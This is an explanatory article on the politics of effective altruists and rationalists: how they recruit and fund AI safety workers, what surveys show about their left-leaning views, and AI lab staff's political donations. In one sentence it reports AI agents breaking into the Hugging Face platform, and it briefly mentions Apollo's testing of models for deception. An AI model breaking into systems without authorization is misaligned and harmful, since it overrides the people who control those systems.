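# The politics of effective altruists and rationalists and their influence on AI safety policy

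## What are effective altruism and the rationalist community, and how do they supply people to AI safety?

Effective altruism and the rationalist community are overlapping movements that have supplied many of the people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In surveys, members of both lean left, with a libertarian minority and very few conservatives. As governments have begun to work on AI policy, the field's critics and some of its members have asked whether these leanings explain the policies it favors.

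### What the two communities believe

Effective altruism, or EA, is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then doing it. The name also refers to the people who take the idea seriously. *A guide to the AI tribes* traces its origin to philosophy circles at Oxford. (Justen, who wrote the guide, discloses that he works at a journalism center that takes money from the movement's largest funder.) Early members gave mostly to charities that improve or lengthen the lives of very poor people, and many still do. This giving rests on an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made decades earlier, that someone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond has no good reason to refuse a similar sacrifice for a child far away.

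Effective altruists came to focus on AI by extending that argument. If distance does not reduce what a life is worth, time may not either, and far more people could live in the future than live now. Human extinction would prevent all of those future lives, so even a small cut in its probability could outweigh a great deal of good done today. Philosophers call this outlook longtermism. By 2019, according to Justen, EA's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. The philosopher Toby Ord made the case in his book *The Precipice*, and 80,000 Hours, an EA organization that gives career advice, steered its readers toward the same view.

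In AE Studio's 2024 report *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 250 effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

The rationalist community grew out of the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list whose members expected technology to lift the limits on human life. They wanted to remove political limits as well as biological ones, so the community had a libertarian strain from early on. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager, and around 1998 he wanted machine intelligence to transform everything as soon as possible, an event known as the singularity. He then tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI, never found an answer that satisfied him, and came to believe that developers should stop. His blogging led to LessWrong,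 a site about thinking clearly. Its regulars believe that people reason badly in predictable ways and can train themselves to do better, for instance by putting probabilities on their beliefs. Many readers found the site through Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction or Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten.

EA is about what people ought to do, while rationalism is about how to think. People can be rationalists without being especially altruistic, and effective altruists who buy malaria nets may not care about AI. In practice, the two groups share friends and websites, and they overlap heavily in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, argues that the overlapping communities have merged into one, with common values and ways of producing knowledge.

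Treating the two communities as one seems about right for tracing careers, but it hides too much about policy. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the largest EA funder, published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He came to share the worry about AI, but Justen describes unresolved grievances between the two camps. They disagree most sharply about Anthropic, an AI company with ties to both communities. People around Yudkowsky tend to see the company as hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, while people around the funder tend to see it as the cautious developer that might set a standard for the rest.

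### From a first book to a job

People usually come to these communities young. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work and asked how they first encountered EA, rationalist or similar ideas. The median age at first contact was 20, and 27 percent were 18 or younger. In 79 of 217 cases, a friend, partner, relative or other personal contact played some part. The rest found the ideas on their own, through a website, a book or a blog.

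Students then join a group, where they read Ord or the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and argue about them over dinner. Some take an online course in AI safety, and some go to a weekend retreat or workshop, where they meet people who already work in the field. 80,000 Hours offers them career guides and a job board.

The next step is a fellowship, a paid trial period under a mentor. MATS, one of the best known, ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2026 in Berkeley, in London or remotely. Fellows received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. The mentors came from AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits, and from the British government's AI Security Institute. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Other programs prepare people for policy work or journalism. A fellowship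 does not always lead directly to a job. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* tracks more than 600 current and former fellows of nine such programs and finds that over 10 percent did another fellowship afterwards.

For *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya, who makes grants on the same funder's team for recruitment and training, asked people whose work she rates highly how they had come to do it. Someone gave one of them, Marius, a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning in order to work on safety, won a small research grant in 2022, paused his doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Catherine found 80,000 Hours before university, joined the EA group at Oxford, did two fellowships and applied to Open Philanthropy for a job in AI governance. Gabe got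 *The Precipice* as a Harvard freshman and ended up at OpenAI. Asya picked successes, so these stories can't be used to estimate how often this route works.

Some people from these communities go on to work in government. Paul Christiano, once a prolific poster on LessWrong, became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. But public institutes have trouble keeping staff, and much of the technical expertise is in nonprofits that depend on grants.

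### Who pays for the route

Most of those grants come from the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, explains that Open Philanthropy began as its partnership with the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, and its announcement dates its AI safety funding from 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI became a formal grantmaking area in 2016, and Justen puts the total since then at more than $530 million. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports $7 billion in giving across all causes so far, and about $2 billion expected in 2026.

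Where the money goes matters more than how much there is. Asya's team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include university groups, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the EA conferences), MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact and Constellation, a shared research center in Berkeley. Coefficient Giving also funds organizations that people go on to work for. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, got $36 million in November 2025. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside analysts. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

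The same funder can therefore support a recruit at every stage, from a first reading group to a salaried job. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, was briefly a second big funder, but it dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

### How much of the field came this way?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA) or the rationalist community. Academic accounts do agree that the field owes them an intellectual debt. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins its history of the field with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and calls the field's trajectory "heavily influenced" by EA, but this claim is about ideas, not the number of people.

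The nearest thing to a number comes from a survey that Asya's team ran in 2023. It asked 329 people, who either worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, with no list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups led with 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20, EA conferences with 12 and Yudkowsky's writing with 11. (Each person could name four, so these figures overlap and do not add up to a share.)

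The best available estimate is 60 percent, but it is rough. The funder chose whom to survey and presumably knows its own beneficiaries best, which would inflate the figure. Some of the programs it funds are technical boot camps with little EA or rationalist content, which also inflates it. Leaving out people influenced only by a book by Singer or Bostrom lowers it. The survey also covered other catastrophic risks, and it measured influence rather than origin, so an engineer who already worked on AI safety and then found an EA conference useful would count. AE Studio's surveys can't resolve the uncertainty, because it recruited nearly all of its respondents through LessWrong and the EA Forum.

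The figure is also becoming out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, some 600 of them in technical research, though one commenter thought even the later number was too low. By those figures, nearly two-thirds of the jobs have been added since 2022. Some of the people in them have no background in either community. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed AI safety in 2023, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move in from other industries. Meanwhile, *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety, so a count of people who call themselves effective altruists would miss them. A fair guess is that a majority of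 the field owed something important to these communities in 2023, and that the share has fallen since.

### Political labels on two continents

Both communities have members in the United States and Europe, where "liberal", a word some members use for their own politics, has different meanings. In the United States, a liberal is on the left and supports a larger welfare state, more regulation of business and tolerance in social matters. In much of continental Europe, a liberal party mainly supports free markets and individual rights, and it is often to the right of center. A Californian and a Dutch respondent who both choose "liberal" on a survey may disagree about most of economic policy.

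"Libertarian" is similarly ambiguous. Americans use it for people who favor small government, free markets and wide personal liberty. In Europe it long referred to anarchists and anti-state socialists, and its French and Spanish equivalents still have that meaning, so Europeans who agree with American libertarians may call themselves "liberal" or "classical liberal" instead. Surveys that ask respondents to choose their own label have the same ambiguity.

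"Left-liberal" is less ambiguous. It describes someone who is left of center on social and economic questions but accepts markets and individual rights. Technocratic liberals trust markets, rights and policy designed by experts. They can be found on both sides of the center, so the term describes a temperament more than a position on the political spectrum. Cosmopolitans believe that people count equally whatever their country, which follows fairly directly from Singer's pond argument. China hawks treat China chiefly as a rival to outpace or contain.

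The American right has split over AI. The tech right consists of technology investors and founders, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who have allied with the Republican Party and oppose most AI regulation. National populists, of whom Steve Bannon is the most vocal, distrust large technology companies and want to restrict them. In 2025 the two camps fought over preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.

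### How politics could reach policy

One obvious way that members' politics could influence AI safety policy is through their own opinions. Two researchers may agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about a licensing agency because one trusts regulators and the other does not. If this influence matters, people who agree about the risk should differ on policy according to their politics.

Personal connections could affect the AI safety field's political reach even where its members' political opinions do not. Max, another of the people in Asya's collection, met a Redwood researcher at a retreat and through him got a teaching post at Redwood's boot camp. He turned that into an internship, then received a job offer from someone he had got to know there. A field that hires this way probably also finds its political allies through friends of friends. If few of those friends are Republicans,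 its proposals will reach Republican offices late or through strangers.

Outsiders' perceptions of the network can decide a proposal's fate regardless of its content, and outsiders disagree about its politics. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, classifies Coefficient Giving as "left-of-center". Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who study EA as a form of philanthropy, note that critics have disparaged it for "conservative political implications". Smith describes critics in the AI industry who think safety fears are overblown and target Coefficient Giving for its EA ties. Such perceptions can feed polarization, in which one party rejects a position because it has become associated with the other. Berger concedes that the EA label has "a lot of baggage at this point" and points out that many of his staff come from outside EA, but his organization still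 pays for much of EA's infrastructure.

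## What are the political views of effective altruists and rationalists?

In surveys, most effective altruists and rationalists place themselves left of center, and very few call themselves conservative. Libertarians made up about 7 percent of effective altruists and 27 percent of rationalists in 2024. It is harder to tell what respondents mean by "left" and whether either community has been moving right.

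### What the surveys found

Nearly all of the evidence comes from three recurring surveys. The first is the EA Survey, run by Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to EA. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* covers 3,567 respondents, and their report on the 2024 survey covers 2,078. The second is a census run by LessWrong's users, which peaked at 3,083 respondents in 2016 and has drawn far fewer since, with only 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. *2022 Survey Results*, the organizer's write-up of that year's census, covers only 186. The third is Scott Alexander's survey of readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander, who also started the LessWrong census, received about 6,000 responses in both 2024 and 2025, and published the latest results in *ACX Survey Results 2025*.

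| Survey | Year | Respondents | Question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey | 2022 | 3,567 | Pick one: left, center left, center, center right, right, libertarian, other | 76.6% left or center left; 2.9% right-leaning |
| EA Survey | 2024 | 2,078 | Same | 70% left or center left; 11.9% center; 7.3% libertarian; 4.5% right-leaning |
| LessWrong census | 2022 | 186 | Pick the label that fits best, or write one in | 33.9% libertarian; 27.3% liberal; 16.4% social democrat; 3 conservatives |
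| LessWrong census | 2023 | 558 | Pick the label that fits best, no write-in | 32.3% liberal; 25.2% libertarian; 22.3% social democrat; 2.0% conservative |
| LessWrong census | 2024 | 279 | Same | 36.4% liberal; 27.5% libertarian; 17.8% social democrat; 5.0% conservative |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2024 | 5,982 | Place yourself from 1 to 10, left to right | Nearly 70% in the left half |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 | 5,975 | Rate Donald Trump from 1 to 5 | 7.4% favorable (4 or 5) |

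The EA Survey and the LessWrong census word their political questions differently enough to affect comparisons between them. In the EA Survey, "libertarian" is an option alongside the positions from left to right, so someone who is both libertarian and center left has to choose one. The LessWrong census has no left-to-right scale, and its most popular label, "liberal", means different things in the United States and Europe.

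In 2024, 16.4 percent of Alexander's readers who also identified as effective altruists put themselves in the right half of his ten-point political scale, while only 2.9 percent of respondents to the EA Survey two years earlier leaned right. This is probably because Alexander's scale has no middle option, so centrists must pick a side. More than half of the 16.4 percent chose the box just right of the middle. Effective altruists who read Alexander are also likely to be more rationalist than other effective altruists. When the same readers picked a political label, almost half chose "liberal", 30.5 percent "social democratic", 15.3 percent "libertarian" and 4 percent "conservative". Readers who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the readership as a whole, and were less often conservative and more often liberal or libertarian.

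### Who answers

All of these respondents are volunteers. Neither community has a membership list, so nobody can check the samples against the real population. Sleegers and Moss suspect that people with weaker ties to EA are less likely to take part.

The LessWrong census has the same problem in a more obvious form. In 2024, 27 percent of respondents said they had written a post good enough for the site's front page, and the organizer rejected the idea that this was true of LessWrong's users in general. The sample also depends on publicity. In 2023, the organizer asked different people to advertise the census on different days and tracked the number of responses. Mentions on two rationalist podcasts produced a bigger one-day jump than a banner on LessWrong. With only 558 respondents, the results could have looked quite different if another podcast had promoted the census.

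Some respondents also decline to answer. In the 2022 EA Survey, 76.6 percent chose "left" or "center left" if people who gave no answer are excluded, but 63.6 percent did if everyone who took the survey is counted. Among the respondents whom the survey team later tried to trace, about 197 had ticked "prefer not to answer" and 79 had said they leaned right. Conservatives in a left-leaning movement have a reason to keep quiet, so the survey may undercount them. But even if all 197 were on the right, the right-leaning share would still be under 10 percent.

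Selection bias could easily shift any of these numbers by several points. But it is unlikely to have created the majority on the left, which appeared in three surveys that recruited respondents in different ways.

### Did effective altruists move toward the center?

The center-left share of EA Survey respondents has risen steadily since 2014, and the libertarian share fell in the early years before leveling off. A sharper change came between 2022 and 2024, when the combined left and center-left share fell from about 77 percent to 70, mostly because fewer people chose "left". The center and the right both grew.

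The number of respondents also fell by about 40 percent. One reader of the results concluded that leftists had probably quit after the movement's recent scandals, and that a mass change of views was unlikely. The survey team could test this by linking some people's answers across the two surveys, because just over 90 percent of respondents in each year had logged in or left an email address.

| Label in 2022 | Not found in 2024 | Found, with a label | Kept the same label | Most common switch |
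|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 228 | 154 | 61 to center left |
| Center left | 73% | 292 | 246 | 32 to center |
| Center | 74% | 54 | 46 | 3 to center right, 3 to libertarian |
| Center right | 85% | 9 | Most | – |

If the share of leftists fell because they quit, they should have dropped out much more often than other respondents. They dropped out slightly more often than center-left respondents, by almost five percentage points. The team saw very little difference between the groups, but with about a thousand people in each, the gap probably isn't chance. Still, it explains little of the decline. Alone, it would have lowered the share on the "left", not counting center left, from about 37 percent to about 34, but the share actually fell to around 26.

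The fall in the "left" share fits better with people changing their label. Of the 228 returning respondents who had previously chosen "left", 74 had chosen something else by 2024, while only eight people moved to "left" from the center left or the center. The resulting net loss of 29 percent almost exactly matches the proportional fall in the "left" share across the whole survey. Careless answers wouldn't produce this pattern either, because people who waver between two neighboring options should move in both directions about equally often, but 61 moved from left to center left and seven moved the other way.

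So most of the change seems to come from people changing their political label. It is less clear whether their opinions changed, since someone who came to dislike what "the left" stood for could choose the adjacent option and keep every policy view. The people who can be traced may also be more committed than those who can't, and a person who seems to have left may only have skipped the survey or used a new address. The "left" share in 2022 was also higher than expected from the three previous surveys, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal.

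There are weak signs that right-leaning people leave more often. The team could not find 2024 responses from 67 of the 79 people who had leaned right in 2022 (about 85 percent), compared with roughly 75 percent of everyone else, but these groups are tiny. The right-leaning share still grew, so most right-leaning respondents in 2024 were new to the survey, had previously chosen another label, or had given no way to match them to earlier responses.

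### Liberals and libertarians on LessWrong

Libertarians were the largest political group in the 2022 LessWrong census, but liberals overtook them in 2023. Between the two surveys, the organizer removed the option to write in a label under "Other". The organizer suspected that write-ins had split the vote like a third-party candidate, and took the 2023 result as confirmation.

*2022 Survey Results* counted 56 libertarians and 45 liberals. The write-in box doesn't explain this gap, since only ten people used it and several of them wrote some version of "none". Even if all ten had chosen "liberal", libertarians would still have finished one ahead.

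The lead of eleven people in 2022 is better explained by chance, which could easily produce a gap that size among only 165 respondents. Three times as many people answered the question in 2023, after the census was advertised much more widely. Across the three censuses from 2022 to 2024, liberals and libertarians together made up about 60 percent of those who chose a label. Liberals were probably the larger group throughout.

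Older censuses can't be used to settle the order, because the answer choices kept changing. The original list had five labels: libertarian, conservative, liberal, socialist and communist. "Social democrat" replaced "socialist" in 2014, and by 2023 there were eleven choices, including "syndicalist" and "reactionary". American respondents were more likely to be social democrats and less likely to be libertarians than the full sample, which surprised the organizer enough to recheck the query.

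### What "left" means to these respondents

A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* called the left majority an artifact. The commenter argued that EA attracts educated urban professionals, who say "left" or "center left" mainly to show which group they belong to but actually believe in technocratic liberalism. The commenter placed them with Britain's Liberal Democrats, the market-friendly "New Democrats" of the American 1990s, and even the moderate, pro-business Republicans who once followed Nelson Rockefeller. On this view, they have much less in common with the Democrats of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, who also count as center left.

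The LessWrong census included questions about political issues as well as political labels. In 2022, about 160 people answered a series of these questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Issue | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Pro-life | Pro-choice | 4.2 |
| Immigration | Restricted | Open | 4.1 |
| Basic income | Strongly oppose | Strongly support | 3.7 |
| Feminism | Very unfavorable | Very favorable | 3.4 |
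| Minimum wage | Lower | Higher | 2.8 |
| Taxes | Lower | Higher | 2.7 |

Effective altruists and rationalists are well to the left of center on abortion and immigration, but slightly to the right on taxes and the minimum wage, which have divided left from right for a century. They favor a basic income, which gives people cash without intervening in the market, much more than a higher minimum wage. This roughly matches the commenter's description.

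The 2023 census only partly supports the "technocratic" half of the label. Respondents rated statements, again from 1 to 5. They agreed strongly that genetically modified crops will make farming more effective (4.6), mostly agreed that climate science is critically important (3.9), and mostly disagreed that people should eat local, seasonal food to save the environment (2.3). These answers suggest that they trust experts. But they gave only 2.0 to the claim that government is good at balancing costs and benefits, and 2.8 to the claim that regulation makes financial markets work well and fairly. They seem to like policy designed by experts but doubt that governments produce much of it.

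Their views on culture were more divided. Responses averaged 3.2, with a wide spread, both to the statement that a "woke" culture has taken over academia and suppresses dissent and to the statement that minority groups favor wokeness over fairness. Responses to the claim that pay and job statistics reveal a great deal of remaining sexism averaged 2.8. American progressives and American conservatives would probably both differ from these averages on all three statements.

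Party ties are more conventional. In the 2022 census 36 people were Democrats. The number of Republicans is either two or seven, because the write-up lists party membership twice with different totals. (It also has three-quarters of respondents voting in one place and three-quarters not voting in another, so the figures need some caution.)

"Technocratic liberalism" is a fair description of rationalists' politics if it allows for a low opinion of actual governments. Whether it fits effective altruists is much less certain, because the EA Survey collects only political labels, and the issue scores come from a different community with several times as many libertarians. Another commenter asked why, if effective altruists are really technocratic liberals, so many choose "left" when "center left" is available. In 2022, more than a third of those who gave a label chose "left". Two years later,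 a quarter of those the survey team could trace had moved to "center left", so some had held the label loosely, but two-thirds had kept it and may well mean it.

The meaning of "left" also varies by country. A Dutch commenter, used to choosing among more than ten parties, found it absurd to call the whole Democratic Party "left" because, in their view, it covers everything except the far right. The commenter still expected EA to lean left by European standards, but thought a party founded on its ideas would look little like existing left-wing parties.

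### Why there are so few conservatives

The American public is much more evenly split. Pew Research Center's *The 2026 Pew Research Political Typology* (2026) sorts US adults into nine groups. The four on the left make up 48 percent of adults and the four on the right make up 44 percent. One group on the right, the Faith First Conservatives, makes up 12 percent, more than twice the share of effective altruists who lean right at all. The comparison is rough because Pew groups people by their opinions rather than by a label they choose, but the gap is far too large to be explained by this difference in method.

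Effective altruists are younger and better educated than the public, and in the United States both traits are associated with more liberal views. The *EA Survey 2022* team addressed this in a reply to a commenter who had suggested youth as an explanation. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, about 34 percent are liberal and 23 percent conservative. Among those with postgraduate degrees, 36 percent are liberal and 27 percent conservative. The gap was much larger among American respondents to the EA Survey, of whom 77 percent were left-leaning and 2.1 percent right-leaning, a ratio of 37 to 1.

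Elite universities might be more politically lopsided than that. The team thought they could explain little, since 61 percent of respondents in 2022 had attended universities outside the world's top 250. But in 2024, almost 80 percent of the respondents who named a university named one in the top 200. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and elite universities may explain more than the team thought.

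Conservatives are also less likely to have heard of EA. Moss mentioned an earlier survey by his team in which about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of it. If youth, education and exposure were entirely separate causes, multiplying their ratios would give about four liberals for every conservative. They overlap, so the ratio they explain is lower. Even the 2024 survey, which had a larger right-leaning share, had almost 16 left-leaning respondents for each right-leaning one.

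The rest has to come from what EA asks of people or from how it treats them. Commenters offered several explanations of the first kind, which are plausible for a movement that sends mosquito nets to other continents. Conservatives may care more about family, community and nation than about strangers abroad, and they may prefer duties and virtues to adding up consequences. Religious conservatives also often give through their churches, and about 80 percent of respondents in 2022 were atheist, agnostic or otherwise not religious.

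It makes less sense for AI safety. One commenter pointed out that an AI catastrophe would kill a person's family and compatriots along with everyone else, so a narrow circle of concern is no reason to ignore it. The same commenter thought that conservatives, especially religious ones, might be more suspicious than average of AI and large technology companies. If this is right, AI safety has few conservatives largely because it recruited through a movement that already had few, rather than because its subject put them off.

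A center-right libertarian in the same discussion went further and could imagine socially conservative libertarians, tired of well-meant government programs that didn't work, founding an EA that used the same evidence and ended up leaning right. The commenter also said that if a movement were this lopsided by race or sex, many of its members would treat the numbers as a sign of discrimination.

A political imbalance can also last without outright discrimination, and long after its original cause has gone, because people avoid places where nobody seems to be like them. Hiring through friends, which is common in AI safety, would have the same effect. Conservatives who do join may say little about their politics, which would make EA look even more left-wing from the inside than it does in the surveys. The higher dropout among right-leaning respondents fits this account, although that finding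 is based on only 79 people.

Moss suggested some experiments that could separate these causes. Researchers could describe EA to conservatives and liberals in different ways and measure who becomes interested. They could also describe an EA conference as having either only liberal attendees or some conservative ones, and test whether this affects people's interest. If conservatives were interested in the ideas but put off by the people, the shortage of conservatives would be much easier to fix. One commenter recalled that the Centre for Effective Altruism once asked for suggestions on how to fix it, but said they heard nothing more.

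### Have rationalists moved right?

Some rationalists think that their community has drifted to the right. One of them withdrew an earlier claim that it was "becoming right wing" but still saw signs of a smaller change. According to this person, members link more often to right-wing writers such as Richard Hanania, and they trust government less and free markets more. Pronatalism, the view that people should have more children, has also reopened arguments about abortion and gay acceptance that had seemed settled. This person suggested that the right-wing share of the community had perhaps risen from 15 percent to 20 percent in ten years.

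The replies were skeptical. Many years ago, LessWrong was already discussing the neoreactionaries, a far-right movement of bloggers hostile to democracy, and arguments about race and intelligence have always gone on in the background. The typical rationalist already had libertarian sympathies a decade ago. For a while the community's main political quarrel was with social justice activism, which made it look more right-wing than it was. One skeptic had sampled several years of the census and found that the proportion of liberals was steady. Another skeptic replied that a rise of five points in ten years could easily happen by chance.

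Conservatives rose from 2.0 percent of respondents in the 2023 LessWrong census to 5.0 percent in 2024, but their number grew only from ten to thirteen, in a sample half the size. The larger change was on the left, where social democrats and socialists together fell from 29 percent to 21 percent. The liberal and libertarian shares both grew slightly. EA saw a similar shift from the left toward the center left over nearly the same period. The evidence for a shift on LessWrong is much weaker, because different people volunteered each year and nobody has tracked individuals from one census to the next.

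The share of Astral Codex Ten readers with a favorable view of Trump rose from 4.3 percent to 7.4 percent after he won the 2024 election. Each survey had nearly 6,000 respondents, so the rise is probably real, but more than nine in ten still did not view him favorably.

The same survey suggests that people inside the community might perceive a bigger shift than there has been because they judge it by its comment sections, where a small and unusually severe part of the community writes. Whenever Alexander writes about crime, his comment section seems to him to fill up with demands for harsher punishment, so he was surprised by his readers' answers to a survey question about shoplifters. For a first offense, 86 percent wanted no jail time, and 66 percent wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. Their answers on homeless encampments were similarly mild. Most would arrest people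 who harass others, and some would also institutionalize those who seem mentally ill, but they would otherwise leave the camp alone.

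## Do AI safety workers share these views, and do politics predict opinions on AI policy?

AI safety researchers also lean left, though less heavily than effective altruists, and hardly any are conservative. It is less clear whether their politics predict their opinions on AI policy. In a 2024 survey of about 125 researchers, how much they valued liberty helped predict whether they supported a pause in AI development, but valuing liberty is not the same as identifying with a political label.

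The community surveys provide little evidence on either question because most respondents are blog readers or charity donors who don't work on AI.

### What alignment researchers believe

In early 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, ran two surveys, one for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and one for effective altruists who don't do this kind of technical work. To be eligible, researchers had to have a current grant, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. For each eligible response, the company gave $40 to an organization the respondent chose. The post *Survey for alignment researchers!* advertised the first survey as short and anonymous.

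| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | About 250 |
| Progressive to some extent | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservatives | 4 | 2 |
| Male | 84% | 60% |
| Age of the majority | Under 30 | Over 30 |

The 25-point gap in the progressive share is too large to be due to chance. About two in five researchers were neither progressive nor conservative. Some of them wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped as "Other".

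Both groups also answered a questionnaire about moral values, which the company scored on three scales: traditionalism (respect for authority and custom), compassion (care for the vulnerable) and liberty (personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to keep one's wealth). Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, with effective altruists scoring higher on compassion than researchers. Liberty scores varied widely, but researchers leaned slightly toward liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it. On these measures, the researchers look more like LessWrong's users, who include a large libertarian minority, than like effective altruists.

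AE Studio warned that the shortage of conservatives could cause the same problems it has caused in academia, especially as both communities do more policy advocacy.

### How far to trust the sample

One respondent, who wasn't sure they qualified as an alignment researcher, heard about the survey on the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training program that was short of money at the time. The chance to direct a $40 donation was a strong reason for this person to fill in the survey. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations that researchers directed, far more than any other choice. AE Studio replied that the camp had appealed publicly for funds, and that only seven of 124 respondents had mentioned being involved with it.

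The EA Survey's team disputed the company's finding that effective altruists see AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. In the team's own, much larger surveys, the most involved effective altruists gave AI risk higher priority than either. The two sides never fully resolved this, although one had asked how promising a cause was and the other how many resources it should get. If the company's sample had unusual priorities, it could also have unusual politics, but its progressive share is close to the left-leaning share in the 2022 EA Survey, which is some evidence that its politics are typical.

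There is no similar check on the researchers. AE Studio recruited through LessWrong and the EA Forum, so it probably missed people who came to safety from ordinary machine learning and never visited either site. It also asked only about technical work, and the policy staff who draft the field's proposals could have quite different politics.

Asking insiders what their colleagues think isn't a good substitute for asking those colleagues directly. Both groups predicted their own community's answers and were often wrong. Researchers thought most of their peers saw alignment and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, but most did not. An insider's sense that "everyone here is a liberal" or "everyone here is a libertarian" may be no more accurate.

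### Where laboratory staff send their money

Donation records have a big advantage over surveys because they don't depend on people choosing to answer. US federal campaigns and political committees must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200.

By the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 directly to campaigns. This works out at about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000. Many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. The top two recipients of Anthropic employees' money were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democratic state legislators who had written AI safety bills in New York and California and were running for Congress. Staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000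 Hours gave to them too. (Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main donor.)

For *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) examined federal filings. They found that the OpenAI employees who gave most supported AI regulation, unlike the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $50 million to a pro-Trump committee and to Leading the Future, a network of committees that opposes strict AI regulation and spent $6 million against Bores. None of his employees gave on anything like that scale. Sixteen of them gave Bores a total of $86,000, and one gave $200,000 to a committee that supported him.

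These figures cover only a few candidates. The fullest count by party is in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, which covers April to June 2026 and comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire.

| Employer | Total from staff | To Democrats | To Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,616,000 | 68.8% | 12.9% |
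| Google | $608,000 | 72.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | $296,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Meta | $245,000 | Over 65% | 22% |
| xAI | $1,641 | 63% | 37% |

Staff at all five companies favored Democrats, as the surveys would suggest, but the exact percentages are less reliable. One Anthropic researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave $500,000 to a committee supporting Bores, about 31 percent of the newswire's total for Anthropic. Without that gift, the company's Democratic share would be about 55 percent. A single gift also made up two-thirds of OpenAI's total. The Google and Meta figures include staff who don't work on AI.

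The newswire's total for Anthropic is also too small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May to Public First, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates) that supports AI safeguards. The total must omit this gift, because subtracting it and Ziegler's half million would leave less than the newswire says went to Republicans. Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

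Including this money would also be a problem because donors to Public First couldn't have known which party would benefit. The group is officially bipartisan, but it passed $3.3 million of that quarter's money to an affiliate that backs Democrats. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that it had divided its transfers more evenly in the previous quarter, with $740,000 for the Democratic affiliate and $300,000 for a Republican one.

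### What donations reveal about beliefs

Giving to a Democrat doesn't always mean the donor is one. Bores and Wiener, who both wrote AI safety laws, were running for Congress in heavily Democratic districts, where the real contest is between Democrats. A donor who wanted an author of such laws in Congress had no comparable Republican to support.

Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page in its tracker of AI-related election money, lists $780,000 in gifts from the company's staff to individual candidates, all of them Democrats. But the tracker includes only recipients connected to AI politics. The page also lists gifts from Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, of $100,000 each to Public First's Democratic and Republican affiliates. He seems to have cared more about AI policy than about party. Google's staff also gave mostly to Democrats on Transformer's list, but six contributions totaling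 $18,500 went to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator whom Public First's Republican affiliate supports.

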